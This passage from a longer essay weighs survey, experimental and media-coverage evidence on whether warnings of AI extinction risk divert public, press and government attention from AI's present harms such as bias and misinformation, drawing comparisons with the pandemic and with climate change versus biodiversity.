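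Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 people inside Ukraine in autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 per cent were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of the least affected and 40 per cent of those in between. This result would be surprising if war used up people's capacity for worry. But the most affected group consists of everyone who chose 10 out of 10, and people who give extreme answers to one question often do so on others. The survey also has no answers from the same people before the war.

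Ekinci and Van Lange used random assignment so that differences in how anxious people already were would not skew the results. In May 2021 they gave 402 British adults either a text about the threat from COVID-19 or one about the history of doors. The COVID-19 text made people more anxious but did not change their environmental behaviour or intentions. A second experiment, on willingness to help refugees, had the same result. The first experiment was large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so a large one is unlikely. However, everyone had already lived through a year of the pandemic, so one more text may have added little. The experiments also measured willingness to act on the other problems, which can stay the same even if worry about them changes.

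Reminders can influence which policies people support. Gregersen and colleagues describe an experiment from *Credible Threat* in which American internet users tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on, the virus or climate change. *Credible Threat* presents this as evidence of a finite pool of worry, but a finite pool of attention would explain it equally well.

### From a pandemic to AI

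AI has not filled hospitals or closed schools, so most people probably fear it less than they feared COVID-19 in 2020. If the pandemic hardly reduced worry about climate change, a weaker fear should reduce worry about other problems even less. This is the best reason to think the results apply to AI.

A threat that grows slowly might still affect other worries differently. The pandemic arrived within weeks, so surveys about a year apart could detect its effects. Worry about AI has grown over several years, alongside wars and inflation, so researchers would struggle to separate any gradual displacement of older worries from the effects of other events. The tweets suggest that displacement wears off as people get used to a threat, but people may not get used to AI if each new system gives them something else to fear.

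The danger from AI is also more disputed. By mid-2020 hardly anyone could ignore the virus, but many people still think AI will never threaten humanity, and a danger they dismiss can't displace their other worries. If political parties eventually take opposite sides on AI, surveys will probably show that worry about it is correlated with a party's other worries, for reasons unrelated to how much a person can worry.

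These studies sampled the general public, so their findings may not apply to people who work on AI risk. Someone who takes a job in AI safety thinks about AI all day, which is a bigger and longer-lasting shift in attention than most survey respondents experienced in 2020. If attention is limited, rather than worry, such a person might be as worried about malaria as before and still do nothing about it.

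Nearly all of these studies also treat climate change as the older worry, and by 2020 it had decades of news coverage and a large movement behind it. Fewer people have heard of biased algorithms or underpaid data workers, so concern about them may be easier to displace. But these harms also come from AI, so concern about AI risk could draw attention to them, as the pandemic did to related problems such as unemployment. Experiments with headlines about AI test more directly which effect is stronger.

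## Whether warnings of AI extinction reduce concern about AI's present harms

The most direct test of the distraction hypothesis is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

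### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short lead texts, about either existential risks from AI, the harms it does now, or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different things in the same tone. Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits on one or more of these scales:

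- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the problem is to occur within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the effect would be if the problem did occur.

In February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability (Study 1). They then realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact instead (Study 2). In June, they asked 4,800 Americans about all three (Study 3).

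People who read about existential risk rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction hypothesis is right, these readers should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how the two groups' ratings of present harms differed. The 95 per cent intervals are approximate and are calculated from the effects and P values that Hoes and Gilardi report. The last column gives P values corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

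| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Difference | 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 at the widest | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
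| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 at the widest | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are increases, though only the first is statistically significant after the correction. If anything, warnings of catastrophe made people slightly more inclined to think AI causes present harms.

### The result that fits the distraction hypothesis

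The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which was 0.42 points lower among people who had read about existential risk. The P value for this difference was below 0.005 before the correction and 0.051 after it, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and without a correction, three or four would be expected to pass that threshold by chance alone. But the correction also makes real effects easier to miss, which is a drawback when the question is whether an effect is absent.

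Study 3 repeated the test, and the impact rating rose by 0.11 instead of falling. The interval around that figure excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The two results differ by 0.53 points, a gap that chance alone would produce in only about 1 in 100 pairs of studies. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap. The gap may also be due to chance, since this could simply be the most extreme of several comparisons.

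A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.05. So a small distraction effect is still quite possible for impact.

### What the experiments rule out

In Study 3, the headlines did not significantly lower the likelihood or impact ratings. The confidence intervals make a drop of more than about a fifth of a point out of ten unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

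A fifth of a point could still matter, because five headlines are very little exposure. On the ten-point scale in Study 3, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by only 0.31 points. The interval for present harms on the same scale goes down to −0.11, so people might still lose about a third of a point of concern about present harms for each point they gain about catastrophe. That ratio is rough, because the 0.31 is also uncertain. Still, it makes the one-for-one trade-off predicted by the simplest version of the finite pool of worry unlikely.

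Longer exposure to warnings can change opinions about catastrophe much more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) surveyed an audience that heard a talk about the danger and then a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to come, so its members were hardly typical. But researchers would be much more likely to detect any distraction from present harms if they also asked an audience like this about biased algorithms and surveillance, before and after the event, than if they showed people five headlines.

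By 2024, most participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study, including those in the control group, had probably seen a year of news about AI and extinction. Any distraction it caused would have affected all four groups alike, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

The ratings also don't measure which problems people would put first. During the pandemic, some people gave the environment lower priority even though worry about climate change hardly fell, and the same could happen with AI. Someone might rate biased hiring software as harmful as ever and still want the government to deal with extinction risk first. The control group also read nothing, so the study doesn't test the effect of replacing a story about bias with one about extinction, as a newspaper may do when space is limited. Critics would learn more by comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present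 harms.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants thought AI was less capable of causing catastrophes than present harms, and thought catastrophes were less likely. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which favours harms that are already happening. Someone who expects disaster in 2050 would give a low answer. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. This is strange, since few things could matter more than the end of humanity, and it suggests that many people used the impact scale loosely.

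Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how important they found other societal issues, but their article gives no result for this question, so its conclusion applies only to harms from AI. Critics have also raised concerns about problems outside AI. Richards and colleagues named climate change and pandemics among the problems at risk of neglect, and the academic paper *AI and the falling sky* argues that a focus on existential risk from AI also brushes aside existential risks from other sources.

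Some readers have claimed more than the evidence supports. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying only in a University of Zurich press release that talk about long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. Such talk could still distract people, depending on how they discuss the risks or how editors and politicians respond to them.

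### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Critics usually have more in mind than the effect of headlines on readers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of the complaint from news articles, blog posts and the 2023 *Nature* editorial, and rebuilt them as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
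   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives come to dominate debates about AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their bills on AI that may exist in the future.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

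The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They accept that investment has grown, with funding for generative AI rising about eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. This is a sensible reading of the timing, although the warnings could still have made a smaller contribution, since calling a technology powerful enough to cause extinction may also attract investors. They add that a richer industry could spend more on reducing both present and future harms.

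Swoboda and colleagues answer the claim that talk of extinction created executives' influence by pointing out that academics, politicians and others signed the extinction statement too. Industry leaders have also long dominated policy debates in other fields, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks, not exaggerating them. AI executives therefore probably owe their influence to money and power they already had. This is a good answer, but it doesn't address whether talk of extinction gave executives a more flattering role, as the responsible people who understand the danger.

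Swoboda and colleagues' case against the third effect is their weakest. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Neither example is strong evidence, because a company can apologize for an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk about the distant future, and it can silence its employees while its executives give speeches about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that such speeches could distract people if they were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. They think this would be risky for a company, because frightened voters might demand more regulation now.

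They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as evidence against the fourth effect. He signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, which shows that politicians can still act on present harms. But legislators had already spent time on the vetoed bill, so the example doesn't settle whether it displaced other work.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention and resources given to one problem are not always taken from another. An interest in extinction can lead people to consider many kinds of harm that might contribute to it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

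Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the argument they rebuilt, but their version is harder to defend than it needs to be because it requires all four effects, whereas a critic needs only one that takes attention from present harms. It also leaves out the simplest mechanism, which is the *Noema* essay's claim that legislators and researchers can deal with only so many risks at once. They discuss limited attention only in reply to the second premise, where they rely on search trends and continued funding for AI ethics. Such evidence can show that attention to present harms didn't collapse, but not how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings.

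Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though this doesn't make the reasoning wrong. Even if the Distraction Argument succeeded, it couldn't show that existential risk is small. People could agree that the warnings take attention from present harms and still think this worthwhile, so the critics also need a premise about which harms matter more.

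### Whether worries about AI rise together

Surveys show that people who fear superintelligence tend to care more, not less, about bias and fraud. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decisions. In it, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The problems included fake videos, job losses, bias, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems themselves. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48.

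Travis M. also reports, as a second piece of evidence for a general level of concern, that a single underlying factor explains about half of the variation in the answers. This is the same evidence as the correlations between the answers, because if 16 questions all correlate with each other at 0.48, the largest factor must account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or about 51 per cent, of the variation.

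Some of the correlation may come from how people answer surveys. One person avoids the ends of every scale, while another picks "extremely concerned" for anything that sounds bad. Since all 16 questions used the same scale and ran in the same direction, these habits would make the answers correlate even if the underlying worries were unrelated. An analyst could subtract each person's average from their answers, but this overcorrects. Each person's adjusted answers must add up to zero, which pushes the average correlation to about −0.07 whatever people think. A better approach would be to include some concerns unrelated to AI and test whether they correlate just as strongly with the AI concerns.

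In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, including an alien invasion, and 17 per cent weren't concerned about any. If each person's answers were unrelated, fewer than one in 1,000 people would have been concerned about all nine, and about three in 1,000 about none. Some people are clearly more anxious than others, or more willing to say they're concerned, and either would make fears about AI positively correlated with one another.

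In Hoes and Gilardi's survey, answers about existential risks and answers about present risks formed two separate factors, so participants did distinguish between them. This is compatible with Clearer Thinking's survey, because the two factors can still be correlated. Clearer Thinking's survey also included only a few concerns about losing control of AI, so a separate factor for them would have been hard to find.

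Given these correlations, the public probably doesn't divide neatly into people who fear extinction and people who care about present harms. But, like the one-off surveys about COVID-19 and climate change, the correlations can't show how an increase in one worry affects the other.

Concern about other problems can also make people less willing to prioritize AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in effective altruism, asked Americans whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and why. About 31 per cent disagreed, and 36 per cent of those, or about 11 per cent of the whole sample, said that other priorities were more important. Among those who disagreed, 43 per cent of younger people gave this reason, compared with 28 per cent of older people.

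The statement probably prompted some of these answers by comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Several people objected to that comparison but may still have wanted something done about AI. However, many brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. One wrote that AI resources should go to "climate change and social movements". These people already think AI competes with other problems for attention, whether or not it has drawn any away from them.

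### What experts worry about

Warnings of extinction might have more influence on experts, who hear them more often. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 international experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers over several rounds. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 to 5, and estimated how likely each was to cause a catastrophe if organizations and governments carried on as usual.

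Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, tied for the highest severity rating at 3.49. But false information, which already does harm, was close behind at 3.44. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and false information a 12.8 per cent chance. A catastrophe here means something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, so the percentages are not estimates of mass death.

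Each expert could also name three top concerns. The most popular were:

- weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent
- concentration of power, at 23.5 per cent
- disinformation, at 22.1 per cent
- the loss of a shared sense of reality, at 21.6 per cent
- dangerous capabilities, also at 21.6 per cent

Even the most-chosen risk received only about twice the 12.5 per cent it would have received if experts had picked at random, so experts as a group are evidently not fixated on one danger. We can't tell from the totals whether the same people chose both present and future harms, because two separate camps could produce the same mixture. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could check which concerns individual experts tend to choose together.

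A larger survey seems to show that AI researchers rarely think about extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. The survey's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), dates the fieldwork to summer 2024. Of the 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?", 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, 8.8 per cent misinformation, 4.5 per cent bias and 3.4 per cent existential risk.

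The 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team separately counted worries about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control (4.0 per cent) and worries about superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent). Together the three categories come to at most 9.4 per cent, close to the figure for malicious use. The form of the question matters even more. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 per cent of the researchers named misinformation and fake news among their concerns elsewhere in the survey, almost nine times the share who wrote about misinformation in the open question. The open question asked what worried researchers most, which left out nearly all their other worries, so the 3.4 per cent figure does not measure how many take existential risk seriously.

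Survey results also depend on who answers. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Either way, a survey that recruits through AI safety organizations will find more concern than one that covers the whole field.

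The two surveys found that most AI researchers still worry about misuse, misinformation and jobs after several years of prominent extinction warnings. Neither survey followed the same experts from before 2023, so they can't show whether those worries would be stronger without the warnings.

### Where AI ranks among other threats

In YouGov's 2023 poll, AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. About 46 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 66 per cent for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53 per cent for a pandemic and 52 per cent for climate change.

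Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The two polls asked different questions, so one can't simply subtract the first figure from the second. In Quinnipiac's release, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill comments that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. So fear of extinction is widespread, but concern about more ordinary misuse is greater. This is weak evidence against the idea that fear of extinction distracts people from misuse, since concern about misuse might have been greater still without that fear.

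AI also seems to have passed climate change in some rankings of people's fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes an October survey by Chapman University in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money. Those are fears about society and jobs, so warnings of extinction may have had little to do with them. Like a loss of share, a fall in rank can happen even if people fear climate change as much as ever.

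People rank AI much lower when asked which problems matter most. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents who had received no prompting ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If AI had crowded out concern about these problems, it should have ranked above at least some of them.

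Trippenbach and colleagues also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers favour campaigns about everyday harms, so others should repeat the test. If the result holds, a campaign that uses its limited airtime to warn of extinction could win less support for regulation than one about jobs, even if it doesn't reduce concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments couldn't detect this effect.

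## Competition for attention in the news and in government

A person who hears about a new danger may add it to their existing worries, but an editor who adds a story to a full front page has to remove another. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, reports that an American network's evening news ran for about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of the *New York Times* usually held seven or eight. A legislative committee can hear only so many bills before a session ends, and a two-day summit has time for only a few themes. Talk of extinction could therefore reduce the attention that news outlets and governments give to AI's present harms, even if it hardly changes how seriously readers take those harms.

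Some of these limits are flexible. A news site has no fixed number of pages, a legislature can set up another committee, and a government can hold an additional summit. But more space doesn't always end the competition. Zhu, writing when 24-hour cable news was fairly new, saw little evidence that the added airtime had brought more issues into the news. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the government's role in the disaster fell as attention to the ferry's owner rose, on blogs and Twitter as well as in online news.

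### How issues rise and fall

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk built their public arenas model around these limits in 1988. An arena is any place where people argue about social problems, such as a newspaper or a legislature. Each has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. People who promote a problem compete to get it into an arena, and they need fresh drama to get it in and keep it there. Attention in one arena also leads to attention in others, since a newspaper story can prompt a hearing, which gives the newspaper another story.

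The result is a hierarchy of problems, which the blog post *Celebrity status* describes using a summary by Geels and Penna. A few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most stay on the margins. If this is right, a new celebrity problem takes the most attention from problems that already had some. A problem that was never in the news has no coverage to lose, though getting any may become harder.

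The economist Anthony Downs had offered a different explanation in 1972, in an essay that *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Downs thought that most big domestic issues in the United States go through five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed but the public isn't, although conditions may be at their worst.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
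3. People realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and some other issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created for it usually survive.

In this account, a new issue speeds up a decline that has already begun. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. Biased hiring software fits that description well. Attention to it might have faded after a few years even if nobody had mentioned extinction, so a fall in coverage alone would not prove crowding out.

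Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested part of the theory by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. This supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention has lasting effects, but the figure is rough. The count includes closures and mergers, and Peters and Hogwood list education among the areas that peaked by the 1960s, although their own figures put its peak in the 1970s.

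The two explanations are compatible. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, call the distinction between them false, because competition between issues moves an issue from one stage to the next.

### Zhu's zero-sum model

Zhu turned the idea of competition into an equation. In a zero-sum process, whatever one side gains the other loses. The equation predicts how the share of people who call an issue the country's most important problem will change from one week to the next:

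change in concern = b × sum of (M × Q) − c × sum of (N × P)

- P is the share of people who name the issue.
- M is the number of news stories about it.
- Q is the share who name a rival issue.
- N is the number of stories about that rival.

M, N, P and Q are all values from the week before, and the sums include all the rivals. M × Q represents people whom coverage of the issue draws away from a rival, and N × P represents people whom coverage of the rival draws away from the issue. Zhu used data to estimate b and c, the rates at which these shifts happen.

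Suppose 20 per cent of people name the budget deficit and 30 per cent name a war, and that last week's news had 50 stories about the deficit and 100 about the war. Let b and c both be 0.001. The deficit gains 0.001 × 50 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points and loses 0.001 × 100 × 20 = 2 points, so its share falls by half a point. If the coverage stays the same, the shares settle at the ratio of stories, with about 17 per cent naming the deficit and 33 per cent the war. In this model, fewer people can name an issue even when its coverage holds steady, because another issue gets more coverage.

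Zhu tested the equation on the deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 48 weeks of news from 1990 and 1991 on the front page of the *New York Times* and three networks' evening broadcasts. War news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as war approached. Deficit news drew people away from the war around the federal government's shutdown in October 1990. But news about the war or the deficit made more people name the recession, probably because reporters discussed what both would do to the economy.

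Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant. The other two relationships were significant in the opposite direction, so the test found as many clear cases of one issue helping another as of competition. The data are also biased towards the theory in two ways. The polls asked for the most important problem, which invites people to choose between issues, so a trade-off can appear even if nobody has become less worried, as in the pandemic surveys. Zhu also had only 16 polls for the 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

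Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, also found that issues mainly compete, using a much longer period of Gallup polls on the most important problem, from 1958 to 2020. The balance between competition and cooperation did not change over that period. These polls use the same kind of question, so they may overstate competition too. Competition was more likely between issues about material security, whereas issues about values such as self-expression more often rose together. Zhu also cites a study of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases in which coverage of one disease either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it. Related problems therefore seem less likely to displace each other, which is relevant to two sets of worries about AI.

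### Climate change and biodiversity

Environmentalists had a similar quarrel before AI researchers did. *How far are biodiversity loss and climate change similar as policy issues* (Zaccai and Adams, 2012) quotes a British newspaper's 2010 remark that public concern about climate change had "rather eclipsed concerns about biodiversity loss". The head of the European Environment Agency had made much the same complaint the year before. Both problems are global, and each has scientists and campaigners who think it deserves more attention.

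Veríssimo, MacMillan and colleagues (2014), in *Has Climate Change Taken Prominence over Biodiversity Conservation?*, searched eight American and British broadsheets from 1989 on. Stories about climate change rose from a median of 0.26 per cent of all articles before 2007 to 1.38 per cent afterwards, while stories about biodiversity stayed at about 0.51 per cent throughout. Biodiversity's share of the two topics' combined coverage fell from about two thirds to just over a quarter, but only because climate coverage grew.

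Biodiversity's loss of share isn't evidence of crowding out, since the extra climate stories could have replaced stories about sport or crime. But the study can't rule out that biodiversity would have gained coverage without climate change. The number of biodiversity stories may also have fallen if the papers printed fewer articles overall, which a percentage wouldn't show.

*Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues, 2018) compared coverage of the same two topics, biodiversity and climate change, in 12 newspapers from Canada, the United States and Britain. The topics had equal coverage until 2000, but by 2016 climate change had up to eight times as much. Legagneux and colleagues write that media attention "switched mostly" to climate change. That wording suggests that biodiversity lost coverage, but an eightfold gap can also arise if only climate coverage grows. They also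 excluded every article that their searches found under both topics, so a story about warming seas killing coral reefs might not count as biodiversity coverage. This exclusion may make the gap look larger than it was.

Climate change may have received more coverage than biodiversity simply because it was easier to report as news. Of the 17 peaks in climate coverage, 14 coincided with events the researchers had listed beforehand, such as United Nations conferences, compared with 5 of 15 for biodiversity. Climate change also had an international scientific panel more than 20 years before biodiversity did, and its target of limiting warming to 1.5 or 2°C fits in a headline. The public arenas model would predict that a problem with regular drama and powerful promoters will get more attention than others, whether or not it takes attention away from them.

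Researchers' attention doesn't fit the idea of displacement well either. Some conservationists feared that biologists would recast their work as climate research to get noticed. Veríssimo and colleagues found that papers on biodiversity kept growing as a share of the scientific literature, to 0.35 per cent in 2010, while papers on both topics reached only 0.03 per cent. The public may have been more easily distracted. Veríssimo and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches between 2004 and 2010 in which interest in climate change grew while interest in biodiversity and conservation declined.

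Climate change has not crowded all other environmental problems out of policy. *Mapping hazards to the global food system* compares how much research, legislation and news coverage different threats to food receive. Climate change gets a lot of all three. Biodiversity loss gets little policy attention for the amount of research on it, but air and water pollution get far more than the amount of research on them would suggest. Competition from climate change is therefore not the only reason biodiversity loss gets so little policy attention.

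According to *The 2026 Oceania Report of the MJA–Lancet Countdown* (2026), Australian newspapers' coverage of health and climate change fell by 60 per cent between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI pushed climate change out of the news. The coverage tended to follow extreme weather, new reports and government announcements, and fewer of those would produce the same fall.

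### An early test on AI

In late 2023, an AI governance specialist examined whether that spring's warnings of extinction from AI had drawn attention away from AI's present harms, and concluded that they probably had not. The specialist acknowledged working closer to AI safety than to AI ethics.

Most of the evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. The analyst assumed that general interest in AI affects both searches about existential risk and searches about present harms, and that interest in existential risk may then affect the searches about present harms as well. With general interest held constant, whatever link remained would be the effect of interest in existential risk. For most of the 14 topics, people and organizations, the estimate could not be told apart from zero. These are the four exceptions, measured in standard deviations of each topic's own search interest:

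| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Actual change in searches after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

The analyst mentioned only copyright as a possible case of distraction, but the interval for "AI ethics" is also below zero. Searches for both still rose strongly, so if warnings of extinction reduced them, other causes increased them by more. Both positive results are for critics: a linguist who co-wrote the reply to the 2023 pause letter and a group that campaigns against biased algorithms. Reporters covering the extinction debate needed opponents to quote, which may have made the critics better known without drawing attention to the harms they work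 on.

The method is weak, as the analyst conceded. It assumes that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. When Sam Altman testified before the US Senate in May 2023, senators asked about jobs and copyright as well as catastrophe. Such a hearing could raise every kind of search at once and hide a real trade-off. People also search for copyright for reasons unrelated to AI. As a check, the analyst applied the model to people who warn about extinction and estimated an effect of only 0.1 on searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is hard to believe that interest in extinction raised searches for Bender four times as much as searches for Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* in March 2023 that AI development should be shut down.

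The analyst also found that prominent AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before, but follower counts measure an advocate's fame rather than attention to a problem. Policy provided better evidence of that attention. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". In the months after the warnings, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. Introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time, though, so the bills are better evidence of what politicians wanted to be seen doing than of what they had time to address.

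This analysis could detect only a large and immediate loss, because it ended about six months after the extinction statement. Governments have since held more summits and passed many more laws.

### Summits and institutes

The critics' strongest example is the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. This reasoning has some merit, since a biased benefits system is usually one country's problem. But most of the summit's attention still went to extinction, and that kind of attention is scarce.

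Later summits did not keep to that programme:

| Summit | Main themes |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most advanced AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Skills, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to computing and data, economic growth and social good |

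Catastrophic risk lost its dominant place on the agenda within 15 months. The AI ethics community gained some of that space for themes such as work and inclusion, but investment and growth took much of it. In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Critics and defenders had argued as if only extinction and present harms were competing for attention, but both lost ground to investment and growth.

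The Bletchley summit also probably didn't divert attention from present harms. Without the fear of catastrophe, Britain would probably not have held an AI summit at all, and the roundtable on rights would probably not have happened. The event even drew attention to present harms. In a speech in London that week, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether it isn't existential for an older man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

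Britain's AI Safety Institute fits the critics' claim better. The government launched it in November 2023 to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute, which has a limited staff, thus dropped one of the AI ethics community's main subjects and kept the gravest risks. But it also gained a new team to study present harms from criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images.

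Politics is a more likely reason for the change than fear of extinction. The government presented it as a turn towards national security three days after the Paris summit, when a new American administration was attacking efforts against bias as political censorship. In its AI plan that July, the Trump administration made a similar choice. It told the federal standards agency to remove diversity and misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, and also called for tests of advanced models for national security dangers. Both governments kept security risks because they suited the politics of the moment. Still, the existence of a graver danger may have made it easier for ministers to drop bias, since they could say they were concentrating on what mattered most.

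### Laws on present harms and catastrophic risks

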